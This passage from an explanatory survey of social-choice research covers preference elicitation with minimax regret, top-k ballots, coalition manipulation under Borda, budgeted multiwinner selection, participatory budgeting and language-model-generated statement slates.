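Lu and Boutilier prove that, under a scoring rule, the strategy never produces a question whose answer is already implied and eventually finds a winner, but they don't prove that it needs few questions. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) makes a similar point about Boutilier's earlier regret methods for a single decision-maker, which limit the loss once the answers are in but don't limit the number of questions in advance. It also notes that a low regret for one set of options generally doesn't carry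 over to another, so a group that has chosen a restaurant may need to answer new questions when another one opens.

### How many questions this saves

Lu and Boutilier tested the strategy with the Borda count on two sets of real rankings. The first was 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, and the second was 3,662 ballots from the Dublin North constituency in Ireland's 2002 general election, each ranking all 12 candidates. A computer answered every question according to these rankings. The table gives the average number of questions per voter before the winner was certain.

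| Method | Sushi, comparisons | Dublin North, comparisons | Sushi, next-best questions | Dublin North, next-best questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current solution strategy | **11.82** | **18.57** | **3.40** | **5.47** |
| Random questions | 20.63 | 31.22 | 5.50 | 8.38 |
| Questions that reveal the most about rankings | 20.64 | 31.82 | 4.18 | 6.91 |
| Full sort | 25 | 33 | – | – |

A next-best question asks a voter to name her favourite among the alternatives she hasn't yet named. The answer reveals more than a pairwise comparison, because it places one alternative above all the remaining ones.

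When the questions were comparisons, the strategy needed about 40% fewer of them than choosing questions at random. Choosing the questions that would reveal the most about people's rankings was no better than choosing at random, so the saving comes from concentrating on the contenders. Much of a full ranking does not affect who wins.

Stopping early saves much more effort. On the Dublin ballots, minimax regret fell to 18% of its starting value after 5.82 comparisons per voter, compared with 24.03 when questions were chosen at random. But this guarantee is fairly loose. With 12 candidates, regret starts at 11 points per voter, so at 18% the best candidate could still be about two positions above the chosen one on the average ballot.

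The Dublin test also used only the 8% of ballots that ranked all 12 candidates, and people who rank everyone may have firmer views than those who stop after three. Real voters might need more questions for this reason, and because the simulated voters never made mistakes or contradicted themselves.

The saving depends on voters having similar preferences. Lu and Boutilier showed this with rankings from the Mallows model, in which each voter's ranking is a noisy copy of one shared ranking. A parameter φ sets the noise, from near-identical rankings when φ is close to 0 to completely random ones when φ = 1. With 100 voters and 20 alternatives, the organiser had to ask more questions as φ rose, and needed almost complete rankings when preferences were near-random. No alternative stands out in such a group, so the organiser can't rule many out early.

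Voters can also get by with communicating less when the alternatives lie on a line, such as from left to right in politics, and each voter likes an alternative less the further it is from her favourite in either direction. De Panafieu and colleagues show that the worst-case communication for instant-runoff voting then falls to order n log m, the same as for plurality. *Multiwinner Voting with Interval Preferences under Incomplete Information* (2025) describes a similar reduction when each voter approves of a stretch of candidates along a line. A binary search finds each voter's place on the line, which cuts the expected number of questions per voter from order m to order log m.

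### What low regret does and doesn't guarantee

Minimax regret limits the loss in points, which may differ greatly from the loss in welfare. In case B of the five friends' election, the museum's max regret is zero because it wins the Borda count on complete rankings, even though the park would produce almost twice as much welfare.

In *Bayesian Vote Manipulation* (2012), Lu, Tang and colleagues, including Boutilier, defend using scores as a stand-in for welfare. They point out that Borda scores track total utility well when utilities come from certain distributions. The defence therefore depends on how well the assumed distribution matches voters' actual utilities.

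But the regret algorithm works for any scoring rule, so a group that knows something about its members' utilities can choose the points accordingly. If it uses the average-utility points from the 2015 paper, max regret becomes the largest expected loss of welfare over all completions, so the guarantee applies to welfare if the model is right.

A stranger problem is that the safest choice may be one that cannot win. Lu and Boutilier give an example with five alternatives, a to e, under 2-approval, which gives one point to each of a voter's top two. In its smallest version there are five voters:

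- One voter's top two are a and b, and another's are b and c.
- The other three have incomplete rankings, but each must rank either a or c first and b below second place.

However the rankings turn out, b gets exactly 2 points. Both a and c already have one point, and they split the three remaining first places between them, so at least one of them gets 3 or more and b can't win. Yet b can trail the winner by at most 2 points, while a and c could each trail by 3.

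Lu and Boutilier don't regard this as a flaw, and suggest that a group that insists on a possible winner can choose the possible winner with the lowest max regret. Their position makes sense when the group wants to avoid a bad outcome, since b is a reasonable compromise if the group can't ask more questions. It is harder to defend when people expect the result to be the winner under the announced rule. The conflict arises only if the group stops asking questions before max regret reaches zero, because an alternative with zero max regret always wins or ties for first.

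### Asking everyone at once

The current solution strategy would interrupt voters constantly and make them wait a long time, because the organiser chooses each question only after seeing all the previous answers. In the sushi test, 11.82 comparisons per voter add up to about 59,000 questions.

Lu and Boutilier, in *Vote Elicitation with Probabilistic Preference Models*, responded to this problem in 2011. They treat the number of rounds, the amount of information voters give and the quality of the result as costs to trade off against one another. Their main example is a single round in which everyone lists their top k alternatives. The organiser chooses k in advance:

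1. She sets the highest minimax regret she would accept and how often she would tolerate exceeding it.
2. She collects sample preference profiles from past votes, or generates them from a model fitted to earlier data.
3. For each k, she keeps only the top k alternatives on every sample ballot and calculates the minimax regret.
4. She picks the smallest k that meets her limit in enough of the samples.

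With m alternatives, estimating the success rate of every k to within ξ, with probability at least 1−η, takes ln(2(m−2)/η)/(2ξ²) sample profiles. For ten alternatives, about 1,150 samples give a margin of five percentage points with 95% confidence.

Lu and Boutilier tested one-round voting on the same real rankings, divided into smaller groups. For groups of 100 sushi eaters, listing five of the ten kinds was usually enough to prove the winner, and listing four usually left little regret. For groups of 50 Dublin voters, listing five candidates almost always brought minimax regret down to 2 points per voter or less, and listing seven brought it down to 0.5. One-round voting thus seems to require voters to list one or two more alternatives than the adaptive method, though the group sizes differ. For most everyday decisions, this small amount of extra work is worth it to avoid waiting for further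 rounds.

The actual losses were much smaller than the guarantees. In simulations with ten alternatives, 100 voters and moderately similar preferences (φ = 0.6), the minimax choice was nearly always the true winner when each voter had named only a favourite. Even with random rankings, the actual loss was below 0.5 points per voter in 97 of 100 runs once each voter had named their top two. An organiser who keeps asking until max regret reaches zero may therefore ask many questions that only confirm a choice that was already right.

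If the samples come from a different population, the chosen k may be too small. The organiser will find out, because she calculates max regret from the actual ballots without using the model, and she can then hold another round.

In *Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates*, Bentert and Skowron (2020) later questioned whether top-k lists are the best information to ask voters for. They analysed a close variant of minimax regret that compares scores by their ratio, and proved that no other method gives a better worst-case guarantee from such lists. But under Borda, the method guarantees that the chosen alternative gets only about k/m of the best score, or roughly 10% if voters list five of 50 alternatives.

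They propose instead that each voter rank a few alternatives picked at random. Two are enough for Borda, because Borda points count pairwise wins, so an alternative's share of wins in random comparisons gives an unbiased estimate of its score. In simulations with 50 alternatives and at least a couple of hundred voters, this method usually produced better winners than top-k lists. The lists did better when rankings were close to random.

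Random comparisons need a large group. If each voter compares two of 21 alternatives, then by Bentert and Skowron's formula it takes about 72,000 voters to estimate the winner's score to within 1% with 99.9% probability. A small committee has too few people for errors to average out, so it would do better with top-k lists or the current solution strategy.

### Voters who misreport their preferences

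All these methods assume that voters answer honestly. Lu and colleagues studied how much damage dishonest voters can do under the Borda count. They assumed that a coalition wants a particular alternative to win and knows only roughly how everyone else will vote. The coalition generates many likely profiles and chooses the ballots that would make its favourite win in as many of them as possible. They measured the damage by the honest voters' Borda scores.

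They first tested a coalition of ten against 100 to 1,000 honest voters, using 2002 ballots from Dublin West. The coalition often succeeded when its favourite was already among the top two candidates, but the average loss was never much more than 3%. They found the same pattern with simulated voters and six alternatives. With φ = 0.8 and 100 honest voters, the coalition had a 68% chance of getting the second-most popular alternative elected, at an average loss of 4%. With 500 honest voters, its chance fell to 8% and the loss to 0.13%.

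The losses are small because a coalition can usually promote only an alternative that was close to winning, and such an alternative tends to be popular with honest voters too. This is reassuring for a group choosing a restaurant, but less so for an election, where changing the winner is itself the harm. The figures again measure points rather than how strongly voters feel.

In these tests, everyone also submitted a complete ballot at the same time. Under the current solution strategy, however, the questions give voters information. When the organiser asks voter 3 to compare b with a, she can guess that both are in contention. If she favours a, she has a reason to put b last, whatever she thinks of c. Lu and Boutilier acknowledge that a coalition could exploit what the questions reveal, but leave open how much harm this could do.

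## Offering several options instead of one

A group doesn't always have to settle on a single option. A shop can stock several films and a city can build several bus routes, though neither can afford to give everyone exactly what they want. *Budgeted Social Choice* (Lu and Boutilier, 2011) proposed a model that covers the range from one choice for everyone to full personalization.

### How the model works

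Each alternative has a fixed cost, which the planner pays once if anyone uses it, and a further cost for each user. The planner assigns every voter to an alternative and tries to maximize total satisfaction, measured in points from a scoring rule:

maximize: the sum, over all voters, of the points each voter gives to her assigned alternative

subject to: fixed costs of the alternatives used + per-user costs of all assignments ≤ budget

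An early set of slides by Lu and Boutilier, also titled *Budgeted Social Choice*, uses a banquet as an example. Each dish needs its own equipment and kitchen staff, and each plate costs something to produce. The planner has to assign dishes to guests because the money could run out if everyone chose the most expensive one.

Suppose 60 voters rank four alternatives a, b, c, d and another 40 rank them d, c, b, a. Under the Borda count, each voter gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points to the alternatives, from first to last. If each alternative has a fixed cost of 60 plus 1 per user, a budget of 160 pays for a single alternative for everyone. The best choice is a, with 180 points. A budget of 220 lets the planner give a to the 60 and d to the 40, so everyone gets their favourite and the total rises to 300.

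In the simplest version, every alternative has a fixed cost of 1, there is no cost per user, and the budget is K. The planner picks a slate of at most K alternatives, and each voter uses the one she likes best. When voters' preferences are scored with Borda points, this is the Chamberlin–Courant rule, which John Chamberlin and Paul Courant proposed in 1983 for electing representative bodies. It reduces to the ordinary Borda count when K = 1.

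### Finding a good slate

The most popular alternatives don't necessarily make the best slate. In the example, a and b have the highest Borda scores (180 and 160), but together they produce only 220 points, because the forty voters get their third choice. The slate of a and d produces 300, even though d has the lowest Borda score.

A greedy method finds this slate by repeatedly adding whichever alternative raises the total most:

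| Alternative | Points gained if added first | Points gained once a is on the slate |
|---|---|---|
| a | **180** | – |
| b | 160 | 40 |
| c | 140 | 80 |
| d | 120 | **120** |

Finding the best slate is NP-hard, even with Borda points and equal costs. But when the planner chooses K alternatives of equal cost, the greedy method achieves at least 1−1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total. This guarantee follows from diminishing returns, since an alternative added to a larger slate attracts fewer voters and each of them gains less from it.

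At every step, adding all K alternatives of the best slate would close the gap between the current total and the optimum. Because returns diminish, at least one of them closes at least 1/K of the gap on its own. After K steps, at most (1−1/K)^K of the original gap remains, which is less than 1/e.

Munagala, Shen and Wang (2021) proved in *Optimal Algorithms for Multiwinner Elections and the Chamberlin-Courant Rule* that, with Borda points, the greedy method achieves at least 1−2/(K+1) of the optimum. This beats the older 63% guarantee from K = 5 onwards and reaches 82% at K = 10. They also calculated that if the planner picks K of m alternatives at random, a voter's favourite on the slate is on average in position (m+1)/(K+1) of her ranking. With three of ten alternatives, that is position 2.75, which is worth 81% of the maximum Borda points. A 63% guarantee is therefore weak, and only a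 very high score is evidence of a good method.

*Achieving Fully Proportional Representation* (2013) gives a better guarantee. For any fixed target short of 100%, a polynomial-time algorithm always reaches that share of the best Borda total. Guarantees are much harder to get for the shortfall, meaning how far voters fall short of their first choices. If the best slate leaves voters 10 points short out of 1,000 and another leaves them 100 points short, the second still has 91% of the best total but ten times the shortfall. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can keep the shortfall within any constant factor of the smallest possible.

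### Results on real rankings

Lu and Boutilier tested the greedy method on about 5,700 complete rankings of five candidates from the American Psychological Association's 1980 election. The association's academics and clinicians were on poor terms at the time. With K = 2, the best slate had one academic and one clinician, as did the greedy slate, which scored slightly lower.

On the same sushi rankings they used to test elicitation, the greedy method found the best slate for every K they tried, in under a second. A commercial optimizer took 13 to 90 seconds.

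Lu and Boutilier report that taking the top K options of a Borda ranking also worked well on the sushi data. They prove that this shortcut always achieves at least half of the best Borda total, though with other scoring rules it can be worse than the best slate by a factor of K. How much a planner gains from choosing a slate as a whole therefore depends on how divided the voters are. Two opposed professional groups can't share a candidate as easily as sushi eaters with overlapping tastes can share popular dishes.

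When serving each voter costs money, the greedy method must also decide how many voters to assign to each alternative. For every alternative, it sorts the voters by how much they like it and finds the "sweet spot", the number of voters that gives the most extra points per unit of extra cost. It adds the alternative with the best ratio, assigns those voters to it and repeats until the budget runs out. With the costs above, assigning sixty voters to a yields 180 points for 120, or 1.5 points per unit. The best ratios for d, b and c are 1.2, 1 and about 0.9. The method therefore picks a, then spends the remaining 100 on d for the other forty voters. If every voter must get an alternative and the money runs out before they all do, the method backtracks.

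In tests with randomly generated fixed costs and enough money for two to five alternatives, this method came within 1% to 2% of the optimum. It took 2 to 5 seconds, compared with 2 to 5 minutes for the optimizer. But per-user costs in these tests were zero or very small, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform on problems like the banquet, where each extra plate is a real expense.

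### Slates from incomplete rankings

*Multi-winner Social Choice with Incomplete Preferences* (Lu and Boutilier, 2013) extended minimax regret to slates. A slate's max regret is the largest number of points by which another slate of the permitted size could beat it.

They give an example with three voters, four alternatives and K = 2. Voters 1 and 2 both prefer a to b and b to c, but haven't said where d belongs. Voter 3 prefers c to a and b to d. The safest slate is a and d. Either a or d must be the first choice of voters 1 and 2, so neither voter can lose anything. Voter 3 might rank both b and c above a, in which case she would lose 2 points, so the slate's max regret is 2. The slate of a and b has a max regret of 3, because each voter's favourite might be missing. If voter 3 then says she prefers a to b, the max regret of a and d falls to 1.

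Lu and Boutilier proved in 2020 that even checking whether one slate's max regret reaches a given level is NP-complete. They therefore build the slate greedily, each time adding the alternative with the lowest max regret given those already chosen. They choose questions by applying the current solution strategy to the last alternative added and its strongest rival.

They tested the method on groups of 100 voters. The greedy slate almost always matched the slate with the lowest max regret. The table gives the approximate number of comparisons per voter before max regret reached zero.

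| Data | Slate size | Current solution strategy | Random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten kinds of sushi | 3 | 20 | 25 |
| Nine candidates in Dublin West | 4 | 15 | 22 |

These savings of about 20% and 30% are smaller than the roughly 40% that the same strategy achieved for single winners. The strategy is more useful to a group that can accept a small loss. Max regret was close to zero after about 10 comparisons per voter on the sushi data and 8 on the Dublin data, and it fell much more slowly with random questions.

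### Whether each group gets its share

A slate with the highest total satisfaction can still leave out the favourite of a majority. Suppose 100 voters choose two of five alternatives with Borda points:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 52 | a, b, d, e, c |
| 24 | b, d, e, a, c |
| 24 | c, e, d, a, b |

The best slate is b and c, with 348 points. It leaves out a, even though all 52 voters in the first group, more than half the electorate, prefer a to both b and c. Replacing b or c with a would gain those voters only one point each, or 52 in total, while the voters in one of the smaller groups would lose three points each, or 72 in total.

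Whether this is a fault depends on what the slate is for. A shop can sensibly stock b and c, since the majority still gets its second choice. But committee members go on to make decisions, so a majority that cannot elect its preferred candidate is less satisfied and also has less influence over those decisions.

Under the fairness-based approach, a group with a given share of the voters should control the same share of the slate. A slate is in the core if no group could use its share to get something that all its members prefer. With K places, this means that no more than 1/K of the voters may prefer the same alternative off the slate to everything on it. In the example, the slate of b and c fails this test, while the slate of a and b passes it with 328 points. Fairness here reduces total satisfaction by about 6%.

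Munagala and colleagues proved that the conflict can be much larger. For any constant factor, there are elections in which a group that many times the required size prefers some excluded alternative to everything on the Chamberlin–Courant slate. The greedy slate can fail in the same way. Slates in the core, however, can't do badly on satisfaction. The average position of voters' favorite alternatives on such a slate is at most 1+1/K times the average for a random slate. Random slates already score well on this measure, so the result is reassuring, but it doesn't show that fair slates come close to the best total.

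A core slate doesn't always exist, so researchers look for approximate versions where a group needs γ times its normal size before its objection counts. No method can guarantee a γ below 2. In *Ordinal Lindahl Equilibrium for Voting*, Song and Nguyen (2026) lowered the best general guarantee from 32 to 6.24. They use the term "budgeted social choice" for any problem in which outcomes have costs and the planner can merge two outcomes without raising their combined cost.

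Their result is a large theoretical advance, but a factor of 6.24 still gives voters weak protection when the slate is small. With 20 places, it protects groups of more than 31% of the voters, although the fair share for one place is 5%. With six places or fewer, it gives no protection against the omission of a single alternative, because the group would have to be larger than the whole electorate.

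The planner can do better by drawing the slate at random. Song and Nguyen prove that a lottery can give each voter at least a 63% chance of being in a protected set, within which γ is only 2. Raising that chance to 95% raises γ to 4.

### Participatory budgeting

Many cities now let residents vote on how to spend part of the public budget. In *Preference Elicitation For Participatory Budgeting*, Benadè, Procaccia and colleagues report that Madrid and Paris each spent more than 100 million euros this way in 2017. They treat the problem as a form of budgeted social choice, but change two of Lu and Boutilier's assumptions. In their model, a resident benefits from every funded project, not only her favourite, and her ranking does not determine how many points each project is worth to her.

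The second change makes the design of the ballot important. Benadè and colleagues compared four kinds of ballot by the lowest distortion that any lottery could achieve with them:

- **Knapsack votes**, in which residents choose their ideal set of projects within the budget, have a distortion that grows in proportion to the number of projects, m.
- **Rankings by value** and **rankings by value for money** have a distortion of about √m, ignoring logarithmic factors.
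- **Threshold approval votes** have a distortion that grows roughly with the logarithm of m. A typical question asks residents to imagine dividing 1,000 points among the projects and to tick those that would get at least 100.

Knapsack votes do no better, in order of magnitude, than ignoring the ballots. If every project costs the whole budget, each resident can name only one project, and the city can't tell whether the resident values another almost as much. Threshold votes give some information about strength of preference, which rankings leave out.

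The researchers also tested the ballots on data from Boston's participatory budgeting elections in 2015 and 2016. Threshold votes again did best, and rules that minimize distortion clearly outperformed the two methods cities were using. These results concern total welfare, so a city that wants each neighbourhood to control its share of the money would still need a fairness condition such as the core.

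### Use in AI systems

Public consultations often ask for opinions in people's own words, so there is no fixed list of alternatives. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, use a language model to write a slate of statements that represents the participants. The model both predicts how highly each person would rate a statement and writes statements that a given group would support. For n people and k statements, the method works as follows:

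1. Find the statement that n/k of the remaining people would support most strongly, judged by the lowest rating among them.
2. Add it to the slate and set aside the n/k people who rate it highest.
3. Repeat until there are k statements.

Lu and Boutilier's greedy method counts every voter at every step, whereas this method assigns each statement to an equal share of the population. If the language model's answers are perfect, the result satisfies balanced justified representation, which means that no group of n/k people all rate some other statement at or above a certain level while all rating their assigned statements below it. In the election with 52 voters, this condition rules out the slate of b and c, because every voter gives 4 points to a and at most 3 to either b or c.

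In a trial on abortion policy, the researchers used 100 US residents' answers to produce five statements, then asked a new sample of 100 to rate them. They matched each statement to 20 people in the way that maximized the average rating. Of the 100 people, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When the researchers gave a language model all the answers and asked for five statements in a single prompt, the figure was 78. The proportional method added little to average satisfaction in this trial, and its main advantage is the guarantee for groups that a single prompt might overlook.

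Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, reintroduced the budget. Each statement uses up part of it according to its length in words, so a tenth of the participants control a tenth of the text. Their guarantee also allows for errors by the language model and weakens gradually as the errors grow. They tested the method on three sets of drug reviews and on 41 residents' suggestions for the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. It had the highest average rating in all four tests, with 3.54 out of 6 for Bowling Green against 3.06 for the best of four simpler methods.

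However, a language model supplied these ratings because the researchers couldn't ask the original participants. Its ratings correlated only weakly with the predictions the method used to choose the statements, so at least one of the two must be a poor guide to what people think.

Boutilier's later work applies the goal of maximizing total user welfare to recommender systems, where content providers may leave if too few users see their work. *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Mladenov, Creager and colleagues, including Boutilier, 2020) shows that sending some users to a slightly less suitable provider can keep niche providers on the platform and raise total welfare in the long run.
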